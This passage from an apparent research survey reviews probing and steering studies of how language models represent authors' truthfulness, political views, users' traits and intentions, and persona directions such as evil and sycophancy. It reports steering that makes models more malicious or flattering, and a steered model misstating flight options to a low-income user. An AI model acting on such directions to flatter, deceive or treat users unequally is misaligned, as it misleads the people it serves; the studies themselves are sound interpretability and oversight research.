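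That explanation also fits the successful case. A network could predict that G will do what the most similar authors do. If those authors are reliable on everything, the prediction looks like an inference from G's general truthfulness, but the same rule gives a falsehood if they aren't. Neither result requires the network to represent truthfulness itself, although a group of similar authors is close to what Joshi and colleagues mean by a persona.

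Joshi and colleagues looked for a more general representation with a linear probe. This time the corpus had four authors and between 8 and 20 operators, and the two readings of each operator added different constants to $x + y$. The probe used the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be true. It was trained on half the operators and tested on the other half, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising which author was right about which operator. The probe scored higher when two authors were reliable on every operator and two were unreliable on every operator than when the authors were reliable on separate sets of operators. There were three runs per setting, and the scores varied more between runs in the second setting.

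This is weaker evidence about truth than it first appears. Since the labels are random and the two readings are equally hard to compute, swapping "true" and "false" would give the same kind of corpus. The successful probe could therefore be detecting which of two groups the author belonged to. The other corpus had no such groups, and nothing else linked the true answer for one operator with the true answer for another, so the probe had little to generalise from. Real-world truths may have more in common than their authors do, for example because they have to be compatible with each other. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the possibility that true answers are simpler or harder to model than false ones in real text.

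They also asked whether the network first identifies the author's type and computes only that type's answer, or computes both answers and then selects one. They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false answer, and tested both on the fourth operator. As a control, they trained similar probes to predict the answer to an unrelated operation.

| What the probe predicts | D (unreliable) | E (mixed) | F (mixed) | G (reliable) |
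|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 93% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 48% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| False answer | 96% | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| Control for the false answer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

Both answers were much easier to decode than the controls, whichever author the equation named. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes and stores both answers, then picks one according to the persona. They suggest that if large models work the same way, fine-tuning could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it picks, without teaching it new answers.

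The design of the corpus offers a less interesting explanation. Even a reliable author gives the false answer up to 20% of the time, so a network that predicts G well has to assign some probability to both answers. The probes read the last layer at the token just before the digit where the two answers diverge, and the network computes its probabilities for that digit from the same activations. Those activations should carry information about both answers simply because both are possible continuations. Consistent with this, the false answer is hardest to decode for G, who gives it least often. A better test would use authors who never depart from their usual reading, or look for the unused answer in earlier layers.

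Every equation began with its author's name, so the network never had to infer who was writing. Joshi and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their experiment therefore complements Andreas's, in which the network had to infer the author's type from the text but never had to predict what that author would write on a new subject.

### Comparing a statement with a stored fact

Ravfogel and colleagues removed names and style. They trained networks on the four-token texts from the entropy calculation, which pair two subjects with answers that are either both correct or both random. A network could recognise a false text before its last token only if it had learned the correct answer to the first question. Their main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 possible answers and a one-layer transformer, with 99% of the training texts truthful.

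Training went through two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the network memorised the facts and gave the correct second answer on more than 99% of truthful texts. It also gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 on false texts, even though the second answer in those texts was random. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could abruptly separate true texts from false ones, and at roughly the same time the network began to give the correct answer a lower probability after a false opening. By then it had seen about a million texts, fewer than 10,000 of them false.

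A larger share of truthful texts slowed the second phase, and the probe could separate true from false only later in training. It still succeeded eventually when 99.9% of the texts were truthful. When all of them were truthful, the signal never appeared in the fully trained network, which fits the entropy calculation.

To explain how the network detects a false text, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which each token has its own coordinates. A token has an input marker $e$, which records that it has occurred, and an output marker $u$, which raises its probability of coming next. The network applies a learned matrix $W$ to the tokens so far and averages the results. If $g(x)$ is the correct answer to subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which answer $y$ belongs, training produces roughly

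$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where the four coefficients are positive.

Suppose the text begins "The capital city of France", "Paris". The subject adds the output marker for "Paris", the answer the network has memorised, and subtracts its own input marker. "Paris" adds the input marker for its subject, the capital of France, and subtracts its own output marker. If all the coefficients are equal, the four terms cancel.

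If the text has "Rome" instead of "Paris", the answer adds the input marker for the capital of Italy and subtracts the output marker for "Rome". Nothing cancels, so four separate markers remain. In general, the squared length of the sum is $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ smaller for a match than for a mismatch.

The next subject, "Churchill's nationality", adds the output marker for "British". The network then divides the whole list of activations by its length. In a small example with 20 subjects and 20 answers, where every coefficient is 1 and the tokens' positions are ignored, the list has a length of about 0.75 after "Paris" and 1 after "Rome". The marker for "British" is $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in both cases, so dividing by the length gives 0.45 after "Paris" and 0.33 after "Rome". The network multiplies these scores by about nine and exponentiates them to get probabilities. "British" gets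 a probability of about 0.60 after the true opening and 0.26 after the false one. In the false case "Paris" also gets 0.26, because the memorised answer to the first question hasn't cancelled.

Normalisation also explains why a linear probe can distinguish true texts from false ones. Before normalisation, their vectors differ mainly in length and scatter around the same centre, so no straight boundary can separate the short vectors from the long ones. But every vector also contains some fixed components, such as a marker for the current position. Dividing each vector by its length leaves this marker larger in the shorter vectors, so the marker's size indicates whether the first answer matched the memorised fact. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in the simplified network, true and false texts are linearly separable at the first answer with normalisation but not without it.

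The parts of $W$ develop in an order that fits the two phases. The part that recalls a subject's answer appears first, followed by the subtractions, and then the part that maps an answer back to its subject. The fully trained network showed signs of the same mechanism, even though it learned its own embeddings and attention. A subject and its correct answer had roughly opposite embeddings along the main axis of variation, so they tended to cancel. Probes outperformed always guessing the more common label only after normalisation.

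The same team then trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by substituting another answer of the same kind, and paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The transformers had two, five or nine layers and included the usual components that the simplified network lacks. They again memorised the facts quickly and only later developed a linear truth signal. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer could separate true from false almost perfectly. The transformers varied considerably in when they began to lower the probability of the correct answer after a false sentence.

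Each of these networks saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on many kinds would use the same signal for all of them. Ravfogel and colleagues leave that question to future work. The phases may also be less distinct in larger models, since *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found no steady improvement in separating what is true from what only sounds true.

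A popular misconception would produce the same mechanism, since the stored fact is simply the answer most common in training.

### Falsehoods that follow a rule

The false answers in these four-token texts are random, whereas a conspiracy site's false claims are consistent with each other. Krestnikov provides the most direct evidence that networks mostly learn consistent falsehoods as readily as truths. When the errors were random, Krestnikov's models came to favour correct mathematics somewhat.

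Larger models showed the same pattern. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on corpora with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, then tested them on new problems. When the errors were random, the models gave the correct answer 54.5% to 56.8% of the total probability they assigned to it and all the possible errors. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, that share was 49.3% to 50.7%, about the 50% expected if the models copied the frequencies in their training text.

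Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The false versions used the same substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of held-out pairs, so they showed no preference for the accurate version. These models were much smaller, with at most 86 million parameters, and their training data included no other source on Japan to contradict an altered paragraph about Tokyo's place in Japanese history.

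Two results suggest that a minority of accurate authors influences a model more when the other authors make unrelated mistakes than when they all repeat the same one. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but a model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. The two results use different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

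Krestnikov, the sole author of this preprint, has withdrawn three claims from its first version. One was that a more complicated set of falsehoods is harder to learn. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, models preferred the correct answer to the particular error in the corpus in 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The models had only divided the remaining probability between two false answers. The results for a single consistent rule avoid this problem because there is only one false answer.

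The false rule that changed only the first multiplication was an exception. Against that rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6% in models with 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest models. Something other than consistency must therefore affect the correct answer's share.

Krestnikov's corpora have no authors, and each problem stands alone. A model given a new problem has no earlier text from which to infer whose rule applies, so the best it can do is divide its probability between the rules. Joshi and colleagues' corpus supplies the author's name, and their network favoured the false reading for D and the true one for G. Knowing the author therefore lets a network keep two consistent sets of rules separate, without making it favour either overall.

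None of the invented authors chooses what to write for its effect on a reader. The invented authors in Andreas's corpus list what they believe, Joshi and colleagues' unreliable authors give wrong answers at fixed rates, and the falsehoods in the other corpora are random or follow a mechanical rule. A deceptive author would choose when to lie, and might open with facts that anyone can check and lie only about the claim that matters. Ravfogel and colleagues' network gives the correct second answer a higher probability after a true first answer, so a false second answer would then produce an especially large prediction error. If many authors in the corpus wrote this way, the truth of the first answer would predict the truth of the second less well, and tracking it would do less to reduce the network's prediction error.

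## Author traits and intentions inside the network

Researchers can still label some traits of real authors independently, such as whether a reviewer liked a film, and look for those traits in the activations of a network trained on real text.

In an early result from OpenAI, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM for a month to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The training used no sentiment labels. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, or units, and one of them tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

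The accuracy is not that surprising, since the verdicts in film reviews are fairly obvious and an older classifier based on words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same reviews. More interestingly, the network had learned without any labels to store nearly everything it retained about sentiment in the value of one unit, and its output depended on that value. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews such as one that began "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme, it generated reviews about broken products and wasted money, though some also contained praise. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later reported a single sentiment direction in each of a range of language models, and used interventions to show that this direction affects their output.

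The sentiment unit may represent the tone of the current passage rather than the reviewer's opinion of the product. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of "local" sentiment, which changes over the course of a review. If a critic quotes a rival's rave before attacking a film, the unit might follow the quotation rather than the critic's opinion. Most of the later work has the same ambiguity, because a direction that appears to track an author's trait may only track the kind of passage that authors with that trait tend to write.

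### The author of a document

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political ideology in three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and members of the 2019–2021 Congress) and recorded the activations just before each statement began. They then used probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score from these activations. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

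Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. They then tested the probes on politicians left out of the training data. In each model, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, where 1 means identical rankings. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well.

Much of that correlation could come from party membership. Suppose the two parties were equal in size and every Republican scored as more conservative than every Democrat. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ranked members within each party at random would then reach a correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 corresponds to only about 0.4 within each party. The models therefore seem to represent more than party, but the overall correlation makes that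 representation look more detailed than it is.

A comparison with a probe given only the party would help to settle this. *Readable, Faithful, Used (2026)* makes a similar comparison for demographic identity, between a probe that predicts a group's real answers to opinion questions and a "group-blind" baseline that predicts the average of the other groups' answers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, raises a related concern, that analysis along a single political axis can confuse several concepts, though it studies the models' own political opinions, not those of authors.

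The probes also worked on news outlets, although Kim and colleagues had trained them only on politicians. When they prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to write as particular outlets, the average prediction from its 32 best heads correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' slant. The probes therefore detect more than politicians' names. Kim and colleagues also report that steering the same heads could make the models' answers more liberal or more conservative.

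However, the prompts always named the politician or outlet, so a model could recall what it knew about them without inferring anything from their writing. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had the same limitation. Kim and colleagues did apply their probes to essays that a model wrote about immigration and abortion without being asked to imitate anyone. The probes estimated a political slant for each token. This is a reasonable way to monitor an essay, but because the estimate can change between sentences, it may reflect the argument being made at that point rather than an author's politics.

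In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models can infer from text alone if a human or an AI wrote it. The German texts included chat messages that students had written for the study, articles from a local newspaper, and summaries of textbook chapters, each with AI-written counterparts. Because the students' messages had never been published, the models could not have memorised them. Laubrock tested six pretrained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

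Linear probes separated human from AI texts well, and so did classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. The models therefore represented the difference, but the probes may have detected little more than word choice. The models used this information poorly when Laubrock asked them who had written a text, often ranking the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Post-training made their answers less accurate on average.

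A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a reversed ranking, since it would affect all the texts alike. But this bias does matter in deployed models. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models about the chat messages, and none of them labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of the AI messages, nevertheless ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The ratings contained information about authorship that was mostly missing from its yes-or-no answers.

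Laubrock fine-tuned a pretrained model on conversations that included about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written news texts. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it ranked human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than those an AI had written. A probe trained on the original model's activations for news texts predicted this reversal. If the probe's direction represented AI authorship itself, it should have distinguished AI from human writing in the same way for all three kinds of text. It more likely represented features of writing that are typical of AI in news articles and of humans in chat messages.

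### Who the user is

Chat users are normally the authors of their messages, and their wording can reveal things they never state. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed LLaMa2Chat-13B for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked a large set of real conversations labeled with these traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. They also built a dashboard that shows users what the probes detect and lets them change it.

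The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the "reading" probes, they added a sentence to the conversation that began "I think the", named the attribute, and stopped just before its value. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations, but the added sentence effectively prompts the model to work out the attribute. The "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is preparing to answer. They were still 91% to 96% accurate, which is better evidence that the model represents these attributes in ordinary conversation.

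To test whether the directions affect answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its kind of user. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions when they steered with the control probes, and for 80% to 93% with the reading probes. The reading probes were therefore worse at changing the model's behaviour, although they were slightly better at reading an attribute. In one case, the model's original answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer stated that there were no direct flights.

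The interventions show that the model has directions for something like "a woman" or "a wealthy person" and that these directions affect its advice, but not that it infers real people's attributes accurately. The invented conversations probably relied on stereotypes, because their prompts included instructions to make attributes such as the user's gender evident. A probe could learn those stereotypes and still misjudge many real women and men.

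*It's How You Ask (2026)* separates a user's apparent gender from a gendered writing style, using 2,068 samples that vary both the style of the message and the name at the end. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe distinguished the dialect associated with women from the one associated with men with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of the name with only 71.7%. A dialect can affect many words in a message while a name is only one or two, so the gap doesn't prove that the model ignores names. Still, a probe trained on natural messages, where style and gender go together, could score highly by detecting style alone. It would be useful to train a probe on dialect and test it on messages in a neutral style that differ only in the name. If it failed, the model might have no single representation of gender that covers both.

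What a chat model takes the user to be can also affect which requests it agrees to answer, as Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?*

### What the user wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent communicative intent, such as whether someone who shares a birdhouse they have just built wants congratulations or a list of faults. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

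Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. The messages in each pair have different openings but the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." A sender who wants recognition might open by saying that they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece, while one who wants evaluation might say "Be blunt" and ask to hear the flaws before publishing. The probe reads the activations after the identical ending, just before the model's reply, so the last words can't reveal what the sender wants.

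The wording of the openings could still reveal the intent, because a probe might only detect that the model has read the word "flaws". Kwon therefore used eight phrasings for each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that counted words scored 48% on this test, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon removed this safeguard and let the wording reveal the intent, the probe scored 100% at every layer. The gradual rise in the main test suggests that the network computes the intent over several layers.

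The probe scored 100% in all six post-trained models that Kwon tested, which came from four families and had up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 99% in the pretrained versions of two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for the argument about prediction because neither version had been post-trained as an assistant. Even without that training, telling a request for praise from a request for criticism helps a model predict the reply in a forum thread.

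The messages that ask for evaluation contain an instruction, so the probe might only be detecting the instruction. In another version, the senders who wanted recognition also gave instructions, such as asking the model to celebrate with them. The probe scored at least 90% in four models, against 69% for word counting. In a harder version, the sender left the intent unstated and said that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going into their portfolio. The probe still scored 87% to 95%, against 65% for word counting.

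A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon varied warmth and intent separately. A probe trained on intent in warm messages scored 83% on neutral ones in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe therefore detects more than warmth, but in Llama the direction for an unstated intent depends heavily on context. Kwon also tested another unstated intent, whether someone describing a difficulty wants support or practical help. The probe scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for word counting.

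Models that represented what the sender wanted didn't always reply suitably. Kwon measured how often each model answered a message seeking recognition without giving unrequested feedback, first by default and then with its activations steered towards "recognition".

| Model | No unsolicited feedback, by default | No unsolicited feedback, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
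| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

For the first three models, the confidence intervals with and without steering don't overlap. The other three already responded well, so there was little for steering to restore. The scores were based on a list of phrases that offer feedback, but three people, including Kwon, also rated 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. Their majority verdicts showed the same improvement, from 71% to 100%.

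Kwon concludes that the first three models represent the intent but don't act on it by default. It would be more accurate to say that they act on it, but too weakly. They offered feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies to people who wanted recognition, compared with 68% to 80% for people who wanted evaluation. Because the replies differed with the sender's intent, the probe, which reads the activations just before the reply, could partly be detecting what the model is about to write.

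Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked almost as well as steering. In Kwon's tests, it raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for reduced the share to 45%, apparently because it prompted the model to help.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe separated the two intents perfectly at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering worked from layer 28 onwards. The usual difference of averages failed at layer 24, and Kwon instead used the probe's weights at layer 30. Kwon didn't test whether the change of layer or method was responsible for the improvement. Searching for a good layer could also have inflated the results, so for two models Kwon chose the settings using some of the objects and measured the effect on the rest. The improvement held up in both models.

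Steering with a random direction of the same size tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B in both directions on 24 messages. The model offered feedback on 17 when steered towards "evaluation" and on 3 when steered towards "recognition", a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 16 and 15, so in both models the intent direction beat the strongest random one by only one message. In longer replies from Qwen2.5-3B, the difference fell to 4, well below that of the strongest random direction. For the distinction between support and help, random directions worked as well as the intended one, which Kwon reports as a failure.

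Steering towards "recognition" also made the models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these people who received feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. The direction may make the model represent the sender as wanting recognition, or it may merely suppress feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the direction is nearly at right angles to one that predicts whether a reply will contain feedback, but two such directions can still influence the same words. Either explanation would lead to this result, since a model that represents every sender as wanting recognition should also withhold criticism from those who bluntly ask for it. A better test would look at behaviour that depends on the sender's intent but is unrelated to feedback, such as the model's guess about what the sender will write next.

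### Characters, the assistant and manners of writing

Other researchers have looked for the traits that a model can express in its own writing. Earlier studies of post-trained models had found "persona vectors", directions that make an assistant's replies more malicious or flattering. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when these directions form. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training, and studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), impoliteness and humour.

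A pretrained model has no assistant to instruct, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a character called Alex. For example, one prompt described Alex as intending to cause harm, and another described him as harmless. Each prompt then gave a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet, and the model continued the text. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and expressed the intended trait. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations as the trait's direction and used it to steer the model on new prompts.

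They could extract directions that worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The effect of the evil direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Twelve billion tokens is early in pretraining, but at roughly four bytes per token it is still slightly more text than Radford and colleagues' entire corpus of reviews.

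The early directions were rough versions of the final ones. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.3 (1 means identical, and unrelated directions would be close to 0), but the early directions could still steer the fully post-trained model. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines a character that the model could already simulate. During post-training, training on example conversations reduced the effect of the impoliteness direction, but the effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell only in the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers.

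The pattern was broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, though its earliest available copy had already completed 1.4% of pretraining. In Apertus, evil directions taken from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. Even statistically clear effects can be modest. In one comparison on OLMo-3, steering raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting point below 2.

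These results show that training on prediction alone can produce directions for broad traits, but they don't show that the model represents them as traits of authors. Impoliteness and humour are, almost by definition, ways of writing. The evil direction comes from text about what Alex does, and many decent people write about cruel characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "character" and "role", and don't try to resolve the ambiguity.

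They do provide some evidence that the evil direction isn't tied to one form of writing. They extracted it from descriptions of Alex, from his dialogue and from stories about him, and a direction from any one of these generally made the other two more evil. But Alex is the villain in all three. To find out whether the direction represents the author, one could test it on a sympathetic reporter's account of a fraud and on the fraudster's own polite letter to a victim. A direction for cruel content might respond more strongly to the report, and a direction for rudeness might respond to neither. Only a direction for the author's character should respond to the letter and not to the report.

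## Truthfulness inside the network, and whose beliefs it tracks

Truthfulness is easier to test than good character, because researchers can check a statement without knowing anything about its author. They can label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false, then look for a difference in a network's activations. That difference could arise because the network has stored the fact, because it has learned that most people would write the first sentence, or because it predicts that this particular author would write it. The truth, what most people would write and what this author would write are the same when ordinary authors state plain facts, so researchers can distinguish them only in a text where somebody believes or claims something false.

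### Early truth directions and the objections to them

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built true and false sentences from tables of data and trained probes to tell them apart. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) review this early work in *Truth-value judgment in language models* and note that the probes outperformed the model's own predictions, but that the probes' output also varied with sentence length and word frequency.

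Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, managed without labels. Let $x^+$ be the activations when a prompt calls a statement correct, and $x^-$ the activations when it calls the same statement incorrect. Burns and colleagues trained a probe $p$ to minimise the average, over many statements, of

$$[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

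The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second penalises the trivial solution of giving both a probability of 0.5. The formula does not refer to truth, but the resulting probes often labelled statements more accurately than the model did when asked directly.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found a single truth direction by subtracting a model's average activations for false statements from its average activations for true ones. The statements were simple and uncontroversial, and a direction found on one set generally worked on the others. Moving the activations for a false statement along this direction made the model more likely to call the statement true.

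Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiments of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The probes failed on negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included negations. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is the capital of France" but fails on "Paris is not the capital of France" may be detecting only an association between Paris and France. Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that coherence isn't enough to identify truth, because other properties, such as being widely believed, are equally coherent.

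Burns and colleagues' formula can't distinguish a perfect truth probe from one that gives 1 to whatever most people believe and 0 to its denial, because both terms of the formula are zero for either probe. It also can't rule out a probe that tracks the opinion of someone called Alice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and also tested the Alice case in practice.

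*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the Alice experiment with the model Mistral-7B and film reviews. Each prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives her verdict on whether a review is positive, which the researchers chose at random. Most of the unsupervised probes classified the reviews no better than chance, as expected if they tracked Alice's opinion. Normalising the activations within each cluster raised the average accuracy. Apparently the network still represented the review's sentiment, but the probes missed it because Alice's opinion was more prominent.

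### Predicting truthfulness from the question

If models represent how truthful an author is, as the persona hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to detect this before the model has stated anything. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of about 820 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Many of the questions have a wrong answer that is common on the web. For example, many people wrongly believe that blood type influences personality. A model that only repeats popular claims will do badly on such questions. Lin and colleagues found that the larger models of the time were generally less truthful, although later work found that the trend reversed at still larger sizes.

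Joshi and colleagues had Alpaca answer a set of questions and used GPT-judge, a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, to label each answer as truthful or untruthful. They then trained a linear probe on half of the questions to predict the label from Alpaca's activations before it began to answer. On the other half, the probe reached an F1 score of about 65% at layer 17. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, and a coin flip would score about 50% here. The probe did no better than chance when it used activations from the instruction, which is the same for every question, and did best when it used activations from the end of the question.

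Joshi and colleagues conclude that Alpaca infers from the question whether a truthful persona should answer it. But a probe could also detect a false presupposition in the question, which makes a model more likely to answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to personas. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects the question's style or false presuppositions. The question's topic doesn't explain all of the signal, since the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories, but the probe did much better on economics than on stereotypes.

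In their second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. As controls, they fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, or MS MARCO, a general question-answering dataset. They also tested each version on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

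| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, rated by GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, rated by people | BIG-bench misconceptions, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a truthful persona that Alpaca already had, because learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. Two other results fit this explanation. Truthfulness also rose on categories of question left out of the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning on 20% of TruthfulQA worked as well as using 80%. If the model had needed to learn each answer separately, the larger set should have helped more.

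The controls show that practice at answering questions isn't responsible. But Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score well by learning to reject whatever a question implies, or badly by learning to accept it. The controls don't rule out this shortcut, because trivia questions would teach the model neither habit.

The BIG-bench results give little support to the idea of a truthful persona. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, while the 95% confidence intervals extend about 11 points either way. The fall from 54% to 31% after fine-tuning on false answers is much clearer. Testing the fine-tuned models on truths that sound false would help, because a model with a truthful persona should accept them and one that has only become contrary should not.

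### False sentences earlier in the text

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so it can't show what the network infers from a particular page. Ravfogel and colleagues left Llama 3 8B unchanged and varied only the sentences before a statement. Using CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks, they measured the probability of the correct language after two true sentences and after two false ones. Over 128 sets of sentences, the log probability of the correct language was 1.52 lower after the false sentences, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely.

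This would be expected if the model treats the false sentences as evidence of an unreliable author. A linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction affects the model's prediction. When they steered the model towards "true" at layer 11, the correct answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

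However, every sentence in the test concerned the same kind of fact. After two wrong languages in a row, a model could continue the pattern of naming wrong languages without concluding anything about the author's general reliability. The author explanation would be stronger if false sentences about capital cities also made the correct language less likely. The steering result would be more convincing if it were compared with the effect of a random direction of the same size, since random directions did nearly as well as the intended one in some of Kwon's experiments.

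Neither experiment settles whose beliefs a truth direction tracks. It might track what the network has stored as true, what the current author believes, or whatever fits the text so far. If it tracks what the network has stored, earlier false sentences would affect what the model writes but not the position of "Anna speaks French" along the direction. If it tracks the author's beliefs or fit with the text, they would change that position.

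### The correct answer beside the author's

One way to separate a stored fact from an author's belief is to build a model that has to track both. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict Alice's answers from the activations in her prompts, then applied it to Bob's. The model gave Bob's answers, but the probe still predicted Alice's correct ones. Even when trained only on easy questions, the probe predicted many of the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts.

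They conclude that these models represent knowledge in a way that doesn't depend on the context. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reports a similar result for recurrent networks, where supervised probes had an AUROC above 0.70 on Bob's hard questions. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

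Bob is an artificial author, though. His name triggers a fixed kind of error, which a network could produce by computing the correct answer and altering it at the end. A real author's false belief affects everything else on the page. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) comes closer to this case, using short stories in which a belief could be right from the main character's point of view and wrong from an all-knowing one. According to Schouten and colleagues, linear probes could accurately decode whether the belief was right from each point of view.

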